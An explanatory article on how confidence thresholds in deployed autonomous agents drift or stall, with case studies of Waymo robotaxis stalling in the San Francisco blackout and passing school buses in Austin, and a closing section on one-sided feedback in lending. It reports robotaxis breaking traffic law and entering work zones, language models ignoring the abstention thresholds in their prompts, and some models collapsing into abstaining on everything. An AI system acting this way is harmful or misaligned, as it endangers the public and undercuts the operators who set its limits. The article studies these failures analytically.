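# How confidence thresholds drift or stall in autonomous agents deployed for a long time

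## What an uncertainty gate is and the ways it can fail over time

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a driverless taxi, a system that approves loans, or a language model that edits files and sends email. Many of these agents have an uncertainty gate, a rule that lets the agent act, or learn from an experience, only when its confidence is above a certain level, called the confidence threshold. Below the threshold, the agent stops, abstains from answering, or defers the decision to a person or another system.

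Engineers usually set the threshold before deployment, using the data they have then. The agent may then run for years, during which the threshold can drift or the agent can stall. A threshold drifts when the error rate it yields changes. A gate meant to let through one error in a hundred actions may come to let through three, or it may start to block actions that would have gone well. An agent stalls when the gate keeps it from acting, or from getting the evidence that would reopen the gate. Waymo's robotaxis stalled when they waited for confirmation during the San Francisco blackout.

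### When acting is cheaper than asking

Suppose an agent can either act or ask a person. Asking costs c. A right action costs nothing and a wrong one costs L. If p is the agent's probability of being right, acting costs (1 − p)L on average, and the agent should act when that is less than c, which rearranges to

p > 1 − c/L.

With L = 100 and c = 1 the threshold is 0.99. If a mistake costs only 10, it falls to 0.90.

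This is a version of a rule that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case where declining to classify carries a penalty of 0.2. The classifier should then commit to a category if the true probability that it is correct is above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Even fairly large errors in a gate's probability estimates therefore matter only when they put a case on the wrong side of the threshold.

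Software agents were already using this reasoning in 1999, when *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program. LookOut estimated the probability that a user wanted to schedule a meeting, and depending on that probability it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar. If H is the harm of acting when the user did not want it and B is the benefit of acting when the user did, acting is better than doing nothing once the probability exceeds H/(H + B). The threshold is 0.5 if an unwanted calendar window annoys the user as much as a wanted one helps, and 0.9 if it annoys nine times as much.

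The simple rule assumes that the person answering is always right. A real help channel, meaning the people and systems that answer an agent's requests, has limited capacity and makes mistakes. If it answers wrongly with probability q, the expected loss from asking is c + qL, and the threshold drops to 1 − c/L − q. With q = 0.02, the earlier threshold of 0.99 becomes 0.97. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), adds that it also matters whether anyone can undo the action. Opening the wrong file is easy to reverse, but an email to the wrong recipient may not be, so two situations with the same risk of failure can call for different decisions.

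### What the confidence number has to mean

All of this assumes that the agent can estimate p accurately. A designer can reward good decisions without providing that estimate. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), for example, a model with a threshold of 0.85 receives 0.15 for a correct answer, loses 0.85 for a wrong one and gets zero for abstaining. Answering has a positive expected reward only when p is above 0.85, but the model still has to work out whether it is.

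The gate uses a confidence score, which may come from a model's internal probabilities or be the number a language model writes when asked for its confidence. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so nine in ten of the cases given 90% turn out right.

If cases scored 0.99 are actually right 97% of the time, then with the earlier threshold of 0.99, acting on each one costs 0.03 × 100 = 3 on average, compared with 1 for asking. Over a thousand such cases, the agent's errors cost about 3,000, when asking would have cost 1,000, and the scores still read 0.99 throughout. Underconfidence costs less per case but is harder to notice. If cases scored 0.98 are actually right 99.9% of the time, the agent asks at a cost of 1 when acting would have cost 0.1 on average, and the waste goes unnoticed unless someone compares the answers it receives with what it would have done.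 *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed in 2000 that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Predictions are sorted into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each bin's mean confidence and its actual success rate, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9 and completes 48 (80%), and gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6 and completes 24 (60%). The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, which looks small. But if the gate opens at 0.9, every action that passes comes from the overconfident bin, where the error rate is 20% instead of the 10% implied by the confidence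 score.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks successes above failures, regardless of its absolute level. The common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The agent with the 100 tasks has an AUROC of 0.62. If it had given every task a confidence of 0.72, its overall success rate, it would have been perfectly calibrated but useless to a gate, as Lin and colleagues point out for constant forecasts in general. Any threshold would then let through every task or none. A score that ranks well but is poorly calibrated is easier to fix than one that ranks poorly, because anyone with enough known outcomes can remap it.

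Language-model agents have been poor at telling their own successes from their failures in tests so far. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on simulated retail and telecom tasks and found that the models' stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.69. Newer models may do better, though progress has been slow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, scored 15 models on calibration, discrimination and several other aspects of reliability, and found that reliability improved only slightly over two years of rising accuracy.

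A low score can also have different causes. An agent may report 0.5 because the outcome is a coin toss, or because it does not know which of two rules applies, one guaranteeing success and the other failure. More data would resolve only the second case. Researchers call uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. Lin and colleagues tie them to different responses. An ambiguous request calls for a question to the user, while a missing fact calls for a search or deferral. A gate that uses a single score cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. This matters over a long deployment because a gate that is closed for lack of knowledge should open as the agent learns, provided the closed gate does not prevent the agent from gathering the data it needs.

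### How a threshold drifts

Drift can happen even when the threshold stays fixed, because the same confidence score can come to reflect a different chance of being correct. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent meets now and those in its training or calibration data.

Even a small shift can make a threshold unreliable. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) studied thresholds meant to keep a model's share of wrong answers within a fixed budget, such as 10%. After a mild change in the mix of question groups, the standard way of setting the threshold exceeded the budget in up to 47% of trials. A change in the prompts could also invalidate the guarantees of the paper's own method, but recalibration restored them. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language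 Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the same model but changed the numerical precision of its weights and the temperature, which controls how random its output is. It tested conformal prediction, a method that produces a set of candidate answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. On one set of questions, averaged over eight models, the candidate sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration, but only 63.9% when they did not. An operator who switches to a cheaper way of running the same model may therefore need a new threshold.

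Shift can also damage the ranking, and then no new threshold helps. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this on models that interpret satellite images. The benefit of deferring the least confident 10% of cases shrank to zero as the shift became more severe, and for the most overconfident models deferral made accuracy worse, because their errors had high confidence. Not every shift damages the ranking. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, removed half the frames from first-person video and found that their activity classifier still ranked its likely errors about as well as before. However, the scores did little better than chance at recognising activities of a kind absent from training.

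A change in how often each kind of case appears is especially hard to catch because the individual cases and their scores look the same as before. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports that every confidence-based detector missed such a change, while a simple statistical test on the mix of decisions caught it in 95–99% of the affected streams.

In other deployments, a rule adjusts the threshold. An operator might have the system defer exactly a tenth of its cases so that reviewers can keep up. If the work then becomes harder, the system still defers a tenth and the extra errors pass through. Where the threshold is set has large effects. In video experiments by Gaus and colleagues, acting only on the most confident 10% of predictions cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, whereas swapping one uncertainty score for another changed accuracy by less than half a point. In their small navigation simulation,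 the collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352 as the threshold went from cautious to permissive.

People also change thresholds. An operator tired of interruptions may lower the setting, or reviewers may start approving requests without reading them, which has much the same effect even though the setting stays the same. Sometimes the cost rule supports a lower threshold. If reviewers become busy and the cost of asking rises from 1 to 5, the right threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.95, and the gate allows actions with up to five times the previous chance of error. The error rate alone does not show whether it results from a sensible adjustment or from fatigue.

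Even before any drift, a confidence threshold written into a language model's prompt may not affect whether the model answers or abstains. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested small open models on short factual questions. Adding a line that permitted the reply "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 100 and a reward of 1 put the threshold at 100/101, or about 0.99, yet the larger models tested still answered almost every question.

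*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports somewhat better results for one model, Qwen 80B, whose confidence predicted when it would abstain, though its decisions still departed from the threshold in its instructions. The obvious remedy is to have a separate program compare the score with the threshold, which considerably reduced losses in tests by Wang and colleagues. Shift remains a problem, however. When Moon calibrated an external threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse at 0.75 than simply offering the model the option to abstain.

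### How an agent stalls

In the simplest kind of stall, an agent defers and then waits, because the help channel is slow or overloaded and the agent has nothing safe to do in the meantime. A whole fleet can halt when too many requests arrive at once, even if every agent follows its rule correctly.

An agent can also stay busy but stop getting the data it needs. Feedback is often one-sided, arriving only for the actions the agent takes and not for those it declines. Suppose an agent estimates its chance of success on some type of task at 0.97, below its threshold of 0.99, and an upgrade then raises the true chance to 0.995. The agent keeps declining these tasks indefinitely because it gets no new outcomes with which to update its estimate. An audit would provide the missing data by having the agent try a case chosen independently of the gate's decision, in order to learn the true outcome.

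An estimate can also stall because new data barely change it. Suppose an agent estimates its success rate as a plain average over its whole history, with 9,700 successes in 10,000 attempts. Even if it never fails again, it needs 20,000 more successes before the average reaches 0.99. The average is also slow to fall. If an agent with 9,950 successes in 10,000 attempts suddenly starts failing 10% of the time, it will make about 56 more errors before its average drops below 0.99, so the stalled estimate produces drift in the error rate. Engineers can give old data less weight, or they can reset the estimate to an earlier saved state and lose some of what the agent has learned since.

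Stalls are easy to miss because the error figures look excellent. As *SHIFT-JEV* observes, a rule that abstains on everything has no violations. Evaluators therefore need to report coverage (the share of cases on which the agent acts) alongside the error rate among those cases. In practice, the method that Salem and colleagues designed to limit errors in every subgroup of questions led at least one model to abstain from an entire benchmark. Moon notes that reinforcement learning with abstention as an option can collapse into always abstaining.

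### Small error rates over many actions

An agent in long use takes so many actions that even small error rates add up. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, given that all earlier actions succeeded, the chance of completing T actions without an error is (1 − 0.0001)^T. The chance of at least one error is about 10% after 1,000 actions and 63% after 10,000. A thousand agents that each take ten actions a day reach 10,000 actions in one day. For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

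The condition "given that all the earlier ones went well" matters because multiplying the steps' average success rates can give a result that is far off, as Lin and colleagues show with a coin. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time, depending on the same coin flip. Multiplying gives a quarter, but the pair succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. In agents, an early mistake tends to make later steps fail too, so failures are concentrated in fewer runs, and more runs finish without a mistake than multiplying would predict.

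The cost rule keeps the average cost per decision low, but it does not prevent an eventual error. At a threshold of 0.99, it allows about 100 errors in 10,000 actions that only just pass. That is reasonable when the loss from an error, L, is 100 and the damage ends there. If a single error can end the deployment or cause irreversible harm, L has to include everything lost afterwards, which can push the threshold so close to 1 that checking it becomes impractical.

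Checking an error rate takes a lot of data. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing n actions in a row without an error is (1 − e)^n. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 checked actions with no errors, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Conditions must also stay the same while these actions accumulate.

Long-term records exist mainly for older systems, such as lending and hospital risk models. For language-model agents, the evidence is mostly short experiments and simulations. Oh and colleagues find that most research on uncertainty in language models still deals with single questions and answers. Lin and colleagues found few direct measurements of how errors depend on one another in deployed agents. Their own experiments stopped at 50 steps, and by then the agents had already become overconfident about finishing the task.

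## Waymo robotaxis waiting for confirmation in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and stayed there. One resident told Fortune that five of them were crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

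Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. But a car may send a request to a remote assistance agent, a person who responds to the cars' requests but does not drive them, to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that the car then waits for the response. The confirmation request is an uncertainty gate, and the remote assistance agents are its help channel.

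Waymo has not made public how confident a car must be to cross without asking. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, the company wrote that its cars ask about ambiguous situations "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed", so at least some requests come from cars that could have gone ahead.

Some signals were out by noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 PM, confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM and resumed it the next day. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

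Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the others, at least 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Waymo's count includes cars stopped in ordinary traffic jams or behind other stationary vehicles, not only those at dark signals, so it does not show how many cars were waiting for a confirmation.

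The city's records are incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a city transit vehicle for 41. Waymo's hotline for first responders, a second channel for help, also jammed. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

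In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, Waymo attributed the problem to the age of its rule. It had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now adapting them to its current scale. The rule had worked in smaller outages, but the business had grown quickly. Fortune reported that Waymo was on course for more than 14 million rides in 2025, over three times as many as the year before. A gate can therefore become unsuitable when many more agents share the same help channel, even if its threshold and the quality of its scores stay the same.

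### Why the requests arrived together

On a normal day, cars send requests for unrelated reasons, such as a blocked lane or an object on the road, so the requests are easy to plan for. Waymo wrote to Markey that it sets staffing based on past requests by city and time of day, and on projected trips and mileage.

Suppose that 800 cars each send one request every 80 minutes on average, and the agents can clear 20 requests a minute. (All figures in this example are assumptions.) About 10 requests then arrive each minute. If the requests are independent, more than 20 arrive in only about one minute out of 600, and the agents soon catch up.

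A blackout gives every car the same reason to request confirmation. If each car now sends a request every 20 minutes, an unremarkable rate for one car, 40 requests arrive each minute. The agents still clear 20, so the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one in line will wait another half hour for its answer. In general, if a requests arrive per minute and agents clear s per minute, then after t minutes the queue is (a − s)t and the newest request will wait (a − s)t/s minutes.

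This assumes that requests keep coming at 40 a minute, which would require more cars to keep entering the area. In a closed fleet of 800, the queue grows more slowly because waiting cars send no new requests. It reaches about 310 cars after half an hour and levels off at 400, or half the fleet. At that point, each car drives for 20 minutes and then waits for 20.

The delay depends sharply on how often the cars request confirmation. If they had sent requests a little less than half as often, the agents in this example would have kept up and most waits would have been short. Even after requests fall back to 10 a minute, the agents need an hour to clear a queue of 600 cars. In San Francisco, reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended service. Either a slow-clearing queue or ordinary gridlock would produce that pattern.

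Under the cost rule, a busier help channel justifies a lower confidence threshold, and a long queue can lower it substantially. Suppose a wrong crossing is 10,000 times as bad as a typical 15-second wait. If the harm of waiting grows in proportion to the time, a 30-minute wait is 120 times as bad as the typical one, and the confidence needed to cross without asking falls from 0.9999 to 0.988. This still understates the harm of asking, because each request also delays every car behind it in the queue. To apply the rule, a car would need to know the length of the queue before asking.

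Other agents can stall in the same way if they share a help channel and a single event can make them all uncertain. For example, if a shared database fails, thousands of a company's language-model agents might all ask the same few reviewers what to do. The harm depends on how a waiting agent affects its surroundings. A paused program often just finishes late, but a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks everyone behind it, including other robotaxis.

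### What held the cars up

Waymo attributes the stoppages to a backlog of confirmation requests. Chinmay Jain, its director of product for driving behavior, repeated this explanation at a city hearing on 2 March 2026. According to The Voice of San Francisco, he blamed the scale of the blackout combined with the system's caution at dark intersections. The timing supports him, since the cars coped for hours and got stuck when requests surged. The high share of stopped cars that eventually drove on by themselves also supports him, as they would have done so if a late answer had released them.

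The few published staffing figures make it harder to explain a backlog by a simple shortage of agents. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all 70 had been available and each request had taken 30 seconds, they could have cleared 140 requests a minute. The 7,000 crossings averaged about 20 a minute over the six hours before the suspension, and only some of them involved a request. A backlog is still quite possible, because Waymo sends each request only to agents certified for that type of question, and the gridlock probably produced many other requests that took longer to answer. The figure of 70 also dates from February, and staffing may have been different on the night of the outage.

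In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, experts suggested that the blackout had cut cellular service and with it the link between the cars and the agents. A Waymo spokesperson partly supported this at the time, saying in an email quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. Five weeks later, in its filing to the regulator, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the volume of requests and did not mention the network. The company told Markey that cars that lose contact can keep driving until they find a place to pull over. Many cars stopped in traffic lanes instead, so either they still had a connection or this fallback did not work as described. Poor connections may have slowed the answers without disconnecting the cars.

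Smith also suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars may have received advice and rejected it, or that Waymo may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than understaffing alone. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the second car in a line doesn't help until someone frees the first, so the order of the answers matters as well as their number.

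Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. City dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 PM, almost three hours before the suspension. There had been a warning six months earlier. According to the SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline during an emergency on 8 June 2025 without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

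Waymo told the hearing that it delayed because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, not immediately cancel trips in progress, and because the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. Neither reason fully answers Koopman. An operator can stop accepting new trips while finishing current ones. The estimates mattered only because Waymo had no queue limit at which it would withdraw cars regardless of the forecast, or at least has not described one.

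Koopman's criticism is compatible with Waymo's account, since a backlog can stop cars and a late suspension can increase the number affected. That combination is the most likely explanation on the available evidence, though the network's contribution is uncertain. Minute-by-minute counts of requests and waiting times would settle much of the question, but Waymo has not released them. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company first refused to disclose even the number of stopped cars, citing trade secrets. Waymo published that number three weeks later. At the March hearing, it declined to give the ratio of agents to cars or say how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic.

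Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their vehicles need remote help, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo told the senator that the raw number was not material because its software resolves the vast majority of requests before a remote agent answers. That may be true of requests in general, but Waymo itself says that a car that asks about a dark signal waits for the answer.

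### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote assistance can also fail by giving a prompt but wrong answer. At about 7:55 AM on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A human agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

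This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, which may have been because the signals were hard to see or simply because of how people drive in Austin. The board has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer.

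Markey's report raises the possibility that a slow connection had given the agent outdated images. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Waymo says the typical one-way delay to its American centers is about 150 milliseconds, and the bus was still signalling when the car moved off. The agent may also have misread the images or answered too quickly. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, and people who confirm one harmless request after another may start approving by habit.

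Waymo says its cars can reject an agent's suggestion. Whether a car should do so depends on how sure it was beforehand and how often agents make mistakes. Suppose a car thought it 95% likely that the signals were active, and suppose agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28.

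That probability is far too high to drive past a bus full of children. If the car had started at 50%, a "No" would bring the probability down to 2%. Waymo has not published its agents' error rate or how its software combines their answers with its own estimate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the car gave the answer too much weight or was already quite unsure. It would be safer for the car to request a second opinion when an answer contradicts a confident estimate and a mistake could kill someone.

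A slow answer would have done almost no harm in Austin, where the car was already right to be standing still. In San Francisco, the harm came from standing still. Pressing agents to answer faster would have helped during the blackout but might have made the Austin mistake more likely. It would be better to set the time allowed for an answer according to what the car is doing while it waits.

The January incident was one of many. Austin school officials reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking the law around school buses, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Waymo had issued a recall in December 2025, in the form of a software update for 3,067 vehicles, but the violations continued. The NTSB's preliminary account describes an exchange with an agent only for the 12 January incident. In the other cases, the cars may never have sent a request, which would be a failure of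 the gate itself.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman counts two failed attempts to stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses. His back-of-the-envelope estimate is that they do this perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, a request that did not depend on this estimate, and Waymo refused. As in the blackout, people outside the company had noticed a recurring failure, but Waymo still decided whether its cars kept driving.

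### More decisive driving and the regulators' response

After the blackout, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross intersections with dark signals "more decisively". It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Jain told the March hearing that, as a result, cars at dark lights in a region-wide outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

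The change removes the confirmation requests that were most likely to arrive all at once. Its effect on safety depends on the source of the cars' uncertainty. If the uncertainty is about whether a signal is out or the cameras have missed a light, information about the district-wide outage largely resolves it, and skipping the confirmation adds little risk. If it is about whether a driver on the cross street will yield, the outage information does not help, and Waymo has lowered the confidence threshold for crossing. That may still be sensible given the disruption a stalled fleet causes.

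Waymo has not published an error rate for crossings under the new rule. The 7,000 crossings in December can't be used to calculate one, because an agent had confirmed an unknown number of them. Even if the robotaxis had made all 7,000 without help, and a check of every crossing had found no errors, we could only say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 crossing in 2,300 goes wrong, which is a weak guarantee for a mistake that could cause a serious crash.

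The fix is also specific to power cuts. An earthquake or a flood would raise different questions in every car at once, and Waymo would need to recognise each type of event in time to send the right information. The new alert should help only if a similar one exists for other kinds of requests. A more general approach is to limit the number of cars on the road to what the help channel can support. The robotaxi company Zoox said in its own reply to Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if needed, will reduce the number of available cars, bring in more staff or move requests to another center. Zoox gave no figures on how well this works, and the December blackout did not test its cars on anything like the scale it tested Waymo's.

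The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency asked the state to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and practise them with local officials. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* sets standards for remote staff and lets officials declare emergency zones that autonomous vehicles must leave and may not enter. However, a car waiting in a queue for confirmation may be unable to obey an order to leave. On 31 March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that the senator had asked the federal road safety agency to investigate remote assistance and was preparing legislation on it.

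Waymo's later trouble with regulators concerned cars that kept going when they should have stopped. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure* reports at least 13 such incidents. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order followed repeated drives into active work zones and a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold traffic in all lanes (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

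There is no evidence that teaching the cars to be more decisive caused the freeway problems. The December update concerned dark signals during power cuts, whereas the department's order concerned work zones and traffic control on freeways. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo responded by pausing freeway driving in all five US regions where it had offered it. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the California restriction will stay in place until the company corrects the problems.

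## Lenders, filters and robots that learn only from the actions they allow

A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it approves the loan. A spam filter that deletes messages has the same problem, because people rarely complain about a message they never saw. A gate that learns from such one-sided feedback can stall permanently, and the stall is hard to notice. Everyone could see the robotaxis that were stuck in San Francisco for an evening, but a lender that wrongly refuses a whole class of applicants can still have a healthy-looking loan book, because the book includes only the people it approved.

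Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, give hiring and college admissions as further examples. They also explain why this differs from ordinary trial and error, in which a learner sees the result of whichever option it picks. A lender that approves a loan learns how both decisions would have turned out, since refusing would have avoided the gain or loss. If it refuses, it learns nothing, although a mistaken refusal still costs it money. Researchers call the resulting records selective labels, because past decisions determined which cases have a known outcome.

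### How an agent gives up on a good action

Suppose an action succeeds 60% of the time. A success gains 1 and a failure loses 1, so the action is worth taking if it succeeds at least half the time. The agent does not know the success rate and starts from a uniform prior, which means that it considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After s successes and f failures, its estimate of the rate is

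(s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

The agent acts while this estimate is at least 50%, that is, while s ≥ f. As soon as failures outnumber successes, it stops permanently, because it gets no more outcomes that could raise the estimate.

Let h be the probability that failures ever outnumber successes. The first attempt fails with probability 0.4, and then the agent has stopped already. If the first attempt succeeds, failures have to catch up by one and then by one more, and each of these happens with probability h. So

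h = 0.4 + 0.6h².

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The correct one is 2/3, because successes outnumber failures on average, so some agents never fall behind. For any success rate p above one half, the same argument gives (1 − p)/p.

Two agents in three therefore abandon an action that was worth continuing. Four in ten agents stop after a single attempt, and those that stop make five attempts on average. The remaining third keep acting, and their estimates approach 0.6. Averaged over all agents, the final estimate is about 0.45, below both the true rate and the threshold.

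A more optimistic prior makes a lockout much less likely. If the prior includes five extra successes, the estimate becomes (s + 6)/(s + f + 7), and the agent stops only if failures outnumber successes by six. That margin must grow by one six times, each with probability 2/3, so the probability of a lockout is (2/3)^6, or about 9%.

The higher the threshold, the less bad luck it takes to block a reliable action. For example, an agent might have a threshold of 0.99 and an action that succeeds 99.5% of the time, so the action fails half as often as the threshold allows. If the agent's prior is worth 99 successes and one failure, its estimate starts at exactly 0.99. A single failure in the first 99 attempts, which has a 39% chance of happening, then pushes the estimate below the threshold and stops the agent from taking the action.

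These agents judge one kind of action in isolation, whereas a real lender predicts repayment from an applicant's features, so it also learns something about the people it refuses from similar people it approves. The trap remains for applicants who resemble nobody the lender approves. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves this for a setting in which a tenth of cases belong to a type that shares no features with the rest. The learner starts with a random sample that includes some cases of this type, then retrains on every case it accepts.

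Suppose the initial sample contains 100 cases of the isolated type, and individual outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the type has a standard error of 0.1. If the type's true value is 0.1 above the cutoff, there is a 16% chance that the estimate falls below the cutoff and the lender refuses everyone of that type. Retraining doesn't help, because the lender gets no new data about them, and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of applicants. Jiang and colleagues warn that this could systematically disadvantage minority groups.

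### The same trap in organisations and in pricing

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. They use it to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and novelty, without assuming that they actually do. Anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what has not will become biased against options that did badly at first, and risky or unfamiliar options are the most likely to do so.

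The bias arises because an agent that overestimates an action keeps taking it and discovers the mistake, while an agent that underestimates it stays away and leaves the mistake uncorrected. Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias persists even if the learner only chooses the apparently worse option less often instead of avoiding it completely. Even among learners that update their beliefs by the rules of probability, most still underestimate an option's value. Replacing a hard gate with one that makes the agent act less often at low confidence should therefore reduce the bias in its estimates but not eliminate it.

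A related failure, called incomplete learning, can occur even when every action produces feedback. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1982 that a controller that keeps refitting a line to its past results and acts as if the latest fit were correct can settle on a wrong setting. N. Bora Keskin and Assaf Zeevi later studied the problem in pricing, where a seller does not know how demand responds to price.

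Suppose a shop sells 100 − 10x items a day at price x. Revenue is highest at a price of 5, where the shop sells 50 items and takes in 250. But the shop believes it sells 120 − 15x items, so it charges 4, which would be the best price if that were true. It expects to sell 60 items at that price and does, because the two lines cross there, so its sales seem to confirm its wrong belief. It takes in 240 a day instead of 250, and would notice the error only if it tried another price. Similarly, when the predictions of an agent with a gate match the outcomes, that is evidence only about the kinds of action the agent currently takes.

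### What it costs to reopen the gate

In the worked example, an agent whose first attempt fails estimates its success rate at 1/3. It stops because another attempt would lose 1/3 on average. However, it should still see a one-in-four chance that the true rate is above 50%. If it could learn the true rate, and then act only if that rate made acting worthwhile, it would gain an average of 1/12 per opportunity, or about 83 over 1,000 opportunities. Learning the rate takes more than one attempt, but the possible gain is large enough to cover the expected losses from many attempts.

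The agent's mistake is to value each attempt only for its immediate result. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, derives the best policy for an agent that also values what it learns. If later gains count for less than immediate ones, the agent should at first accept cases somewhat below the break-even rate, then become stricter as data accumulate. It may eventually stop accepting cases for good. If only the long-run average matters, the agent should never stop completely, whatever the evidence so far. A permanent stop is therefore easiest to defend when the deployment is nearly over or the action rarely comes up.

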